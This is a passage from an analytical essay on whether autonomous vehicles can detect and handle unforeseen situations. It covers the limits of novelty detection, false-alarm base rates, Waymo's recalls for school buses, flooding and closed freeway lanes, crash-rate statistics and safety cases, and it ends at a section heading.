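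A system can't always tell that its assumptions have failed, partly because novel and ordinary inputs can look alike. Suppose 1% of ordinary images and 50% of novel ones show an indistinct grey lump on the road. If one situation in 10,000 is novel, an image with a lump is about 200 times as likely to be ordinary as novel, so the detector should ignore it. If half of all situations are novel, the image is 50 times as likely to be novel as ordinary, so the detector should flag it. The training images are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can learn from them which answer is right.

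Learning to detect novel inputs can be impossible even if they never look like ordinary ones, because a finite number of examples does not show the full range of ordinary inputs. If every object a system has seen is less than 1 m or more than 2 m high, an object 1.5 m high may be novel, or it may be of an ordinary kind that the system has not seen yet.

Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when novel images differ clearly from ordinary ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to another common measure, the probability that a detector ranks a random novel input as more unusual than a random ordinary one. This measure does not depend on how common novelty is, but similar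 impossibility theorems hold for it.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) let the algorithm use as many examples as each case required. They found that detection can still be impossible when ordinary and novel inputs never overlap, which disproved a conjecture from the earlier work. Detection becomes possible if every novel input is more than a known distance τ from every ordinary one. The algorithm can then draw a ball of radius τ around each example it has seen and flag everything outside the balls. No novel input can fall inside a ball, so the algorithm catches them all, and false alarms become rarer as new examples fill the gaps.

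Choosing the right measure of distance is then difficult. An image of a lorry carrying traffic lights may be close, pixel by pixel, to one of a lorry waiting at a junction. Engineers would need a measure that reflects how objects relate to each other, so they would have to decide beforehand what kinds of difference matter. The theorems do not imply that practical detectors must perform badly, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that they may work because real data are more favourable than the worst case.

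### When nearly every alarm is false

Even a detector that does well in tests can be almost useless on the road if novelty is rare. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is novel, and a detector catches 95% of novel situations but also raises an alarm in 5% of ordinary ones. In a million situations, it would catch 95 of the 100 novel ones but raise 49,995 false alarms, so only about 0.2% of its alarms would be correct.

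| Situation | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (100) | 95 | 5 |
| Ordinary (999,900) | 49,995 | 949,905 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms, or about 0.2%, are real. The small model tested by Brusnicki and colleagues would have the same problem. In its test, 97% of alarms were real, but half of the images were anomalous. If one scene in 10,000 were anomalous, only about 0.3% of its alarms would be real.

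A car that judges one situation every ten seconds and stops at every alarm would make about 18 needless stops an hour, but would meet a novel situation only once in 28 hours. Stopping at every alarm is worthwhile only if a justified stop prevents at least 526 times as much harm as a needless one causes. That may be true of a slow vehicle on an empty military base, but it is very unlikely on a motorway, where a needless stop can itself cause a serious crash. If the car asked a person instead of stopping, it would send about 18 requests an hour, whereas the earlier calculation of remote staff was based on one.

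For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about one in 10,500. Engineers would need to see no false alarms in about 32,000 ordinary situations to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. The small model's test set contained about 510 ordinary images.

One possible remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row, though this takes time. If errors were independent, three consecutive false alarms would occur in 0.0125% of ordinary situations, and about 41% of triple alarms would be real. But an odd shadow that triggers the first alarm will probably still be there for the second and third, so the improvement in practice would be much smaller.

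A milder response helps more. At each alarm, a car travelling at 30 m/s could slow to 24.5 m/s for ten seconds, and at that speed it could stop for a load 50 m ahead. With 18 false alarms an hour, it would drive at the lower speed about 5% of the time, reducing its average speed by only about 1%. The alarm would have to come a few seconds before the load was 50 m away, and following drivers might not like the constant changes of speed. But a detector whose alarms are nearly all false can still be useful if responding to each one causes little disruption.

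### Flagging only the surprises that matter

Supporters of novelty detection can argue that a detector should flag only novelty that would change the decision. For example, a car painted in an unfamiliar pattern is new, but other drivers can treat it like any other car.

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, build this idea into a detector. They train a robot in a way that lets them calculate a limit on how badly it performs on average, measured for example by its failure rate, in environments like those used for training. If the robot does significantly worse than this limit, the detector signals that the environment has changed in a way that harms the robot's performance.

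Suppose the limit is a failure rate of 10%, and the robot drops four of the first five objects it tries to lift in a new warehouse. If its failure rate were still 10%, the chance of at least four failures in five attempts would be about 1 in 2,200. A change in lighting that did not affect its grip would not raise an alarm. However, the robot has to finish an attempt before it knows whether it has failed. That is acceptable for a robot arm that drops boxes, but a car cannot wait for several crashes. The car could count near misses instead, as Farid and colleagues do with a drone's distance from obstacles, but there may be no time for a second measurement after the first serious surprise.

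Other monitors watch a task while it is under way. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that some failures come from a series of related errors, so checking each input separately can miss them. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) estimates how far a robot has got with its task, because progress tends to stall in unfamiliar conditions. Trained only on ordinary runs, the method ranked a disturbed run as more unusual than an ordinary one about 91% of the time on one group of tasks and 85% on another. A rival detector also trained on disturbed runs reached 92% on the second group. A stalled robot arm usually does little harm, but the method could miss a danger to a car, which can make normal progress along its route while heading towards a fallen load.

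Ideally, a car would judge whether its uncertainty matters before it acts. It could plan for each possible explanation of what it sees and raise an alarm only if the best actions differ. With the fallen load, it would raise an alarm if a motorcycle was approaching in the next lane, but not if that lane was free.

The relevance check works when the true explanation is among those the car considers, but it relies on the same beliefs that may be wrong. A car that mistakes a fire hose for flat debris may compare several kinds of debris, find that it can drive over all of them, and conclude that the uncertainty is irrelevant. The action monitor tested by Adejumo and colleagues was weakest in similar cases, missing more than half of the cases in which a car ignored a real hazard.

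Filtering by relevance also makes the cases the system needs to detect rarer. Suppose only 10 of the 100 novel situations in a million would change the decision, and a filter removes 99% of the false alarms while keeping 95% of the relevant cases. About 500 false alarms would remain alongside nine or ten real ones, so just under 2% of alarms would be real. That is ten times the earlier share, but still far too low for a car that stops at every alarm.

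### From an alarm to a decision

Even a system that always detected when its assumptions had failed would still have to choose what to do next. The Cruise car detected that it had been in a collision, but then pulled over with the pedestrian underneath it. A car that slows down for standing water may still drive into it.

The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes AESOP, a system that compares the current situation with previous experience and then has a language model select a fallback. Ganai and colleagues consider a fixed list of fallbacks too rigid. They point out that the instruction "land in a parking lot" may sound sensible but could lead a drone to crash into people.

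Their own system, FORTRESS, relies on a separate monitor to raise the alarm and plans the response. Because a vision-language model can take several seconds to answer, FORTRESS looks for possible landing places during normal flight and stores their positions. When the monitor raises an alarm, the drone plans a path to one of them, avoiding people, fires and other dangers on its list. Ganai and colleagues report that this improved safety in simulation and on a real drone. However, the alarm must still come early enough for the drone to reach a landing place, and the list must include the dangers present below.

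*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) connects the alarm to the response more directly. The method groups past failures and gives a vision-language model descriptions of the groups to help it spot danger. In a closed-loop demonstration, the monitor could match the current scene to a type of failure because that type had happened before. It then handed control to a simple path planner, which prevented a collision.

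## Whether correcting known failures prepares a system for unknown ones

A monitor that matches a scene to an earlier type of failure helps when that type of failure recurs. Developers who correct failures one at a time expect each correction to help in the next situation too, even if it is somewhat different.

The robotaxi company Waymo provides the best-documented test of whether correcting known failures prepares a system for unknown ones. When a manufacturer recalls vehicles in the United States, it sends the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) a dated account of the defect and the remedy. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update, and the cars may stay in service throughout. Waymo wrote these accounts itself, so they are better evidence of what happened than of why it happened.

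### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed on 10 December 2025, describes cars that stopped or began to stop for such a bus and then drove on too soon.

Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. Waymo then changed how its software predicts other road users' intentions, in a release dated 20 August 2025 that reached much of the fleet in mid-September. After the change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car would move off to clear the path. The feature had not caused this problem before.

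The first known case was on 22 September. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that such events were becoming more frequent and found the cause. The company decided on 30 October to release a correction outside its normal schedule, installed it between 5 and 17 November, and decided on 2 December to file a recall. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

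The filing's account fits a valid but unsound decision, though the filing doesn't use those terms. The decision to drive on followed from the car's belief that it was blocking the bus, which was presumably false, since the driver of a bus with its stop arm out is not trying to leave. The car also ranked its goals wrongly (a failure of intent, in Rueß and Burton's terms), because it should stay where it is while children cross even if it is blocking the bus. Waymo's remedy corrects the ranking, so it should work even when the car wrongly believes it is blocking a bus.

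The case also shows how a software change can create a failure elsewhere. The feature for priority vehicles already existed, and a new prediction method made it dangerous. Any later correction could have a similar side effect.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether Waymo's software fix had worked. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the query is not a finding and that the total number of incidents is not public.

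NHTSA's statement is good evidence that the problem continued, but it does not show how much the correction helped, because the two periods differ in length. Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the installation. If NHTSA's count runs to the opening of the query, roughly 36 weeks of school followed. At an unchanged rate, about 80% of incidents would fall in the later period. Even if the correction had prevented 70% of those later incidents, the later period would still contain the majority (36 × 0.3 = 10.8, against 8).

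Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March 2026. This is weak evidence too, because schools close for the summer and the first known case, which Waymo found through its own monitoring, did not lead to a citation.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed on 6 May, states that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that this happened in San Antonio, Texas, and that the water swept the car away.

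The car's belief about the water was roughly right. The car could carry out its decision, but the decision failed on actionability because it left the car in a state it could not manage. The decision may also have been invalid. If the software ranked staying in control above making progress, driving into water that might be impassable did not follow from its beliefs and goals. The filing gives neither the ranking nor the probability that the software assigned to deep water, so whether the decision was valid remains open.

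The car could probably have stopped. With a delay of 0.5 s and cautious braking of 4 m/s² on a wet road, a car needs about 49 m to stop from 40 mph, but only about 14 m from 20 mph. The filing limits the defect to "higher speed roadways", which suggests that the response depended on the type of road. Perhaps the designers feared that other traffic would hit a car that stopped on a fast road. If so, they had decided in advance not to stop on such roads, which was a bad decision for deep water.

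Waymo restricted its operational design domain the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This was an interim remedy, and NHTSA asked for an amended report describing the final one.

The restriction may not have been enough. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Even a well-chosen weather limit would not have covered flooding from the burst water main in the earlier underpass example. In that case, the car would need a better response to water it has already detected.

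### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The spring events in the table come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), as amended on 2 July.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car drives past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more cars do the same |
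| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until it has introduced countermeasures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall |
| 16–29 June | It installs new software |
| 25 June | It begins to return to freeways |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
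| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed with cones |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two further recalls |

The filing lists 13 entries in the spring and also refers to unspecified "other events". Press reports date the return to freeways to July, but the filing's start date of 25 June is more reliable.

The cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs. If they took the ramps to be open, driving on was valid but unsound. In the Bay Area, according to Waymo, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A car that did not recognise the zone made an unsound decision, but one that recognised it and entered anyway may have had accurate beliefs and the wrong priorities. Waymo does not say in the filing which cause applied to which car.

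Waymo's June remedy addressed both causes. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better and weigh them more heavily relative to other hazards. It also slowed a car whenever the car detected that it might be in one. The company changed how it handled planned closures and made more remote assistance available.

Slowing down is the most general of these measures, because the car only has to suspect a problem, not identify it. It also lets the car carry out more decisions in time. With the dry-road figures used earlier, a car needs about 67 m to stop from 65 mph but only 13 m from 25 mph. A passenger in one of the May incidents told CBS News that his car had sped up among the construction signs.

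The autumn incidents occurred with these measures in place. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. These entries are probably among the eight incidents that Waymo counted up to 6 November. According to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", and three days later three more cars entered lanes marked off with cones.

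Wilkins also quotes a description of the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Improper recognition suggests unsound decisions. Failing to avoid a closed lane could include cases where a car recognised the closure too late to leave the lane, which would be a failure of actionability. Determining which kind of failure occurred would require the cars' logs.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November. In a statement quoted by CBS News, the DMV called Waymo's freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers present. It noted that the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action. The restriction will stay until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

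Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service in its other markets. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the company was still working on a remedy for closed lanes as of 30 November.

### Instructions from police officers

The DMV also cited an incident on 6 November, when a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol officers who were conducting a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, holding traffic back while others clear debris or deal with a crash ahead. Rivers reports that the Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

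No published filing explains this decision, so any diagnosis is inference. The car may have treated the patrol car as a slow, erratic vehicle and looked for a way round it. Passing would then have been valid but unsound, because the patrol car was closing the road behind it. If the car had got through, it would have driven towards people who believed the road was empty.

Waymo's June software improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles, but according to the filing, this applied when a car detected that it may be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen on a stretch of freeway with no cones or signs. If the software worked exactly as described, the correction would not have applied there, even though the car needed much the same skill.

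In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police because an officer swerving with the lights on probably didn't want drivers to speed past. He had no specific rule for the situation but knew enough about police officers to manage without one.

One of the two recalls of 19 November concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. According to the filing, as summarised in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a Waymo car stopped at a junction on 8 May when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from view. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A federal crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* probably describes the same event. It lists the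 location as Austin, a speed of 8 mph and only property damage.

The decision to move was valid if it was based on the premise that nobody was telling the car to wait, but it was unsound because the officer's instruction still applied while the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished installing a correction on 6 November. A narrow correction would make the car keep track of hand signals, while a broader one would make it keep track of any reason for waiting until there was evidence that the reason had gone.

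The school-bus case follows the same pattern, in which the cars reacted properly at first and then moved too soon. The car in San Antonio slowed for the water and then went on. Waymo's software may therefore have a general weakness in deciding when caution can end, and separate corrections for buses, water and hand signals might not fix it. But three cases are few, and recalls probably over-represent cars that move too soon, because regulators are less likely to treat waiting too long as a safety defect. Some of Waymo's cars did wait too long during the power cut of December 2025.

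### The case that the repairs do not carry over

The freeway record supports this reading best. After the April events, Waymo introduced what it called "improved awareness and response to freeway closures", but seven cars entered closed lanes in May. There were eight incidents in about five weeks after the June software, and three in one day after the change of 6 November.

In Phoenix, the cars drove past signs on ramps into planned construction zones, while in the Bay Area they were already on the freeway and drove between cones. A narrow correction that taught the cars to obey ramp signs would not necessarily have taught them what a row of cones means.

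The November incidents, however, involved cones marking a closed freeway lane, which is exactly what the June recall addressed, so the correction may simply have failed on the problem it was designed to fix. In that case, the incidents are weak evidence about whether corrections carry over to new situations. Only a detailed description of the November scenes could settle this. The repair was incomplete if the cones, lighting and lane layout closely resembled those of May, and probably too narrow if they differed.

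### The case for a normal learning curve

The number of failures can stay the same or rise while a system improves, because the fleet is growing. The recall documents give a rough idea of the growth.

| Document | Date | Vehicles | Cars covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| School-bus recall | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Fifth-generation system |
| Flood recall | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Fifth and sixth generations |
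| Construction-zone recall | June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth generation, able to use freeways without a driver |
| School-bus query | 6 November 2026 | 2,895 | Cars under review by NHTSA |
| Closed-lane and hand-signal recalls | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 each | Fifth and sixth generations |

The Machine Record, a register of incidents, mentions a report that gave 3,871 for the November recalls. That is the June figure, but Rivers and AutoSpies both give 4,488 for November. The figures are counts of cars that ran the software in question, not cars that misbehaved. They cannot be added because the same cars appear in several rows.

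The figure rose by 46% between the first recall and the last, although the two groups do not match exactly. Waymo also added freeway service in Austin in September, and by November it allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). With more cars driving on more freeways, Waymo's fleet will encounter closed lanes more often.

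Accident counts alone can mislead. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year, but an analysis in the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that the company's crash rate per million miles was falling. Waymo's defenders can add that it pulled its cars off freeways within a day of the May events, and that the 11 autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

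The absence of collisions is only limited evidence of safety. If each entry into a closed lane carried a 20% chance of a collision, 11 independent entries would still pass without one about 9% of the time. Entries into the same closure on the same night are not independent, which weakens the evidence further. A driverless car in a closed lane also endangers workers who have stopped watching for traffic, even if it hits no one.

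### The exposure data that would separate them

The 13 spring entries came within 38 days and the 11 autumn entries within 40. We would need to know how often the cars encountered closed lanes in each period to tell whether they had improved. The encounter counts below are invented.

| Autumn encounters, if there were 1,000 in spring | Spring failure rate | Autumn failure rate | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
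| 850 | 1.3% | 1.3% | No improvement |
| 4,400 | 1.3% | 0.25% | About 80% fewer failures per encounter |

To count the closures its cars encounter, Waymo would have to compare their routes with the road authorities' records of closures. Miles driven would be a poor substitute, because a car that drives mostly at night, when crews close lanes, may meet ten times as many closures per mile as one that drives at noon. Counting only the closures that the software recognises would leave out the failures, which are the closures it missed.

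Even with perfect exposure data, the counts are too small to show a modest improvement. If the entries were independent, the ratio of 13 to 11 would be uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction, so a fivefold improvement would be detectable but a 30% improvement would not. Five cars made the same mistake on 19 April and seven on 18 May, so the number of separate closures may be a better measure than the number of cars.

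A fall in the overall failure rate would still not prove that the repairs work on variants. Suppose that 4,000 of the 4,400 autumn encounters were of kinds that Waymo had used to develop the June software, and that the cars failed in one of them. Suppose also that the other 400 were variants, and that the cars failed in ten. The overall failure rate would be 0.25%, much lower than in the spring, but the rate for variants would be 2.5%, about twice the overall spring rate.

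Waymo can therefore distinguish between the two readings only if it sorts the encounters by kind. Under either reading, failures per encounter should fall for the kinds of closure Waymo used to develop the corrections. For other kinds, they should also fall if corrections generalise, but stay about the same if corrections are narrow. Waymo would need to choose the kinds before looking at the results, because otherwise it could call every failure a new variant.

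Waymo would also have to separate encounters the cars handled from those it avoided by changing the map. Keeping a car away from a planned closure is sensible, but it gives no evidence about how the car would behave at an unplanned one. Waymo says it will continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel, which could supply the missing figures at less risk.

### Hard cases that specialists had already named

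These situations were all known in 2019. Harel, Marron and Sifakis had already listed police instructions and badly marked diversions as hard cases, and they mentioned landslides, which pose much the same problem as a flooded road with no barrier across it.

Waymo had also specified behaviour for most of these situations. Its cars were supposed to stop for school buses, obey officers and stay out of closed lanes, so the situations were not strictly unexpected. The traffic break may come closest to being unexpected, if the designers had no rule for it. Most of the record is therefore evidence about whether corrections extend to other examples of a known difficulty, which should be easier than preparing for one nobody has identified. Even if every repair had worked, that would not have shown that the cars were prepared for unknown difficulties.

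A broader correction might better prepare a system for unknown failures. Waymo's June software applied a version of the slow-down rule from *Expecting the Unexpected* to construction zones. The same rule could cover a weaving patrol car, standing water and an officer hidden by traffic, but it would not help if the car wrongly classifies the lane as open.

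## What evidence would justify trust in decisions nobody foresaw

Waymo's recall notices describe individual decisions that went wrong, yet its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. A regulator deciding whether to rely on such cars in unforeseen situations can examine their overall record, the company's argument that they are safe, and how they reached particular decisions.

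### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, calculated in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven.

If a fleet's death rate is *p* per mile, its chance of covering *n* miles without a death is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

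With *p* = 1.09/100,000,000, this chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 275 million miles. If a fleet covers this distance without a death, we can therefore be 95% confident that its death rate is no worse than the human one. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, quotes RAND's estimate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

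Aerospace researchers had already made similar arguments. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) complains that Kalra and Paddock cite neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, who wrote about the limits of testing almost 25 years earlier.

Waymo had nearly covered the required distance by the end of June 2026, with 271.3 million driverless miles. But the company considers this too little to compare fatal crashes statistically and does not report them as a separate category. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) gives a higher human rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024, which would reduce the required distance to about 250 million miles.

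Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, warn against comparing a local fleet with national totals. Those totals include roads the fleet never uses. They also count people killed, whereas a company counts its own vehicles that were in fatal crashes.

The calculation also assumes that the cars stay the same, although a software update can change how they make decisions. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, because separate figures for each release would include too few crashes for firm conclusions. The combined total includes both the update that led its cars to drive past stopped school buses and the releases before it.

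### Waymo's crash record

Injury crashes are much more common than deaths, so researchers need fewer miles to compare their rates. According to Waymo, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Waymo's figures also imply that its cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

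The human figures come from police reports in the same areas, and Waymo adjusts them for where in each city its cars drive, but not for the time of day. It also raises the human injury rate to correct for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made an independent comparison in the preprint *Rise of the machines*. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal crash records from several companies. They removed duplicates and incidents that did not count as crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, which left 736. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the event to the police.

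Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The researchers' judgements of which crashes were reportable were subjective, but they would have had to overlook about 140 for the rates to be equal. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

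Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models with modern driver assistance.

| Source | Driverless miles | Human comparison group | Main results |
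|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Drivers on surface streets in the same areas | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, July 2021 to December 2024 | Drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Overall driving population | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |

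Researchers cannot calculate such rates for most of Waymo's competitors, because the companies do not publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files federal crash reports, but it can compare only the types of crashes, not how often they happen.

These studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been safer than average human drivers on the city streets where they operate. They use overlapping data and Waymo's own mileage figures, but an error would have to be very large to reverse the result. However, the crash comparisons leave out freeways, so they don't cover the driving that California has stopped. They also leave out bad decisions that happened to end without a collision, such as passing a school bus while a child was crossing.

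### What the overall record can hide

A fleet meets each kind of rare situation only a few times, even over hundreds of millions of miles. Suppose a kind of situation arises once per million miles. In 275 million miles, the fleet meets it about 275 times. If the cars handle it properly every time, the true failure rate *q* could still be as high as the value for which

(1 − q)²⁷⁵ = 0.05

This gives a *q* of about 1.1%. For rarer situations, the limit is much weaker.

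| How often the situation arises | Encounters in 275 million miles | Highest failure rate consistent with no failures, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Once per million miles | 275 | 1.1% |
| Once per 10 million miles | About 28 | About 10% |
| Once per 100 million miles | About 3 | About 63% |
| Not yet encountered | 0 | 100% |

A car could fail every time in a rare situation without changing its average crash rate much. If the situation arose once per 10 million miles and always led to an injury crash, it would add 0.1 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.77, still about 80% below the human rate.

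Defenders of the overall record can reply that rare situations don't each need a separate test. If there are 1,000 kinds of rare situation, each arising once per 100 million miles, the fleet meets one every 100,000 miles on average, or 2,750 in 275 million miles. If the cars handled all of them, their average failure rate in rare situations would be below about 0.11%.

This is a good reply, but it requires a record of how the cars handled rare situations, including those that did not end in a crash. Like the method for estimating unseen kinds of event, it also assumes that future surprises will come from the same mix as past ones. A new city or a software change can alter both the surprises and the car's response.

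Most crashes may have little to do with surprises. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A company can therefore lower its average crash rate a great deal by handling ordinary driving better.

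### A safety case for situations outside the specification

Before releasing software, Waymo uses its safety framework and safety case to decide whether its cars are safe enough. It treats crash data only as a later check.

UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 for machines that operate without human supervision, is built around a safety case. It lists topics the case must cover but does not set an acceptable crash rate or prescribe particular tests. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how safety cases are usually structured. A claim is a statement that is true or false, evidence consists of facts such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

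Suppose a company claims that "the car responds acceptably to situations not in its specification". The company could divide this claim into smaller ones, as illustrated below.

| Claim | Possible evidence | What still requires judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "Acceptably" has a definite meaning | Human crash rates, traffic law, studies of competent drivers | How much risk is acceptable, and for whom |
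| Unspecified situations are rare | Fleet records and estimates of unseen kinds | Whether future traffic will resemble the records |
| The car usually notices them in time | Tests on situations that the developers have not seen | Whether the tests resemble real surprises |
| If it does not notice, its speed and distance limit the harm | Braking tests and proofs about safe sets | Whether the assumptions about grip and other drivers hold |
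| It has a manageable response | Tests of stopping, swerving and remote assistance | Whether the response will be available when many cars need it |
| The company corrects failures quickly | Incident reports and tests of each correction | Whether a correction covers variants |

The argument has to connect these claims. Suppose that a car meets an unspecified situation every 10,000 miles, that it responds acceptably 99% of the time, and that one in 20 unacceptable responses causes an injury crash. Such situations would lead to one injury crash every 20 million miles. If the car responded acceptably only 80% of the time, they would lead to one every million miles, a higher rate than Waymo's present one for injury crashes of all kinds.

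The conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether the true figure is 99% or 80%. A company can measure this figure on a set of test situations, but somebody must judge whether it applies outside that set. More tests of the same kind would make the measurement more precise but wouldn't show whether it applies to other situations.

Lee and colleagues add that AI makes such arguments harder, because developers discover some of an AI system's abilities and failures only after training it. When there is no agreed right answer to test against, developers often argue that a system is no worse than an existing one. This comparison weakens the argument, because the existing system may never have met a formal safety standard either.

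Lee and colleagues propose, among other things, linking the claims in a safety case to measurements taken while the system is in service. For example, a company could claim that its cars stay out of closed lanes and state beforehand how many violations would disprove this. Waymo would probably have had to withdraw such a claim after its autumn incidents, before California intervened. Lee and colleagues write mainly about generative AI, and their case study concerns software that evaluates government tenders, so they provide no direct evidence that the method works for cars.

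A safety case still has an advantage over an average, because an outsider who doubts that the car will notice surprises in time can challenge that claim and ask for better evidence. But the outsider needs access to the details, and Liu and colleagues find that companies' testing procedures remain largely inaccessible to the public. A company that writes its own case also has an interest in concluding that the car is safe, so an independent assessor should be free to reject the case.

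### What recorded decisions reveal

An investigator can check whether a decision was valid by comparing the action with the beliefs, goals and constraints the car had at the time. The car must record these as it drives, because public filings such as Waymo's on the San Antonio flood do not give them in enough detail. A written explanation from the driving model is not enough, because changing the explanation does not always change the car's path.

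To check soundness, the investigator also needs to know what was really there. If the sensors missed a motorcycle, the log could still show "next lane free". Police video, recordings from other cars or an inspection of the road might reveal the motorcycle. People collect this evidence after a crash, so soundness is usually easier to judge then than after an uneventful trip.

Engineers can find out which error mattered by replaying the recorded sensor data through the software, changing one assumption and seeing whether the decision changes. In the Cruise collision, they could correct the map's label for the lane and check whether the car would have stayed where it was. If so, the wrong label contributed to the second movement. But once the car acts differently in the replay, the recording no longer shows how other people would have responded, so engineers have to simulate their responses.

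Companies can also test their software in simulations of crashes that involved human drivers. Waymo reports that, in simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest that the software avoids many human errors. They are weaker evidence about situations that are easy for people but hard for the software, because such situations rarely appear in records of human crashes.

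### Tests on situations the developers have not seen

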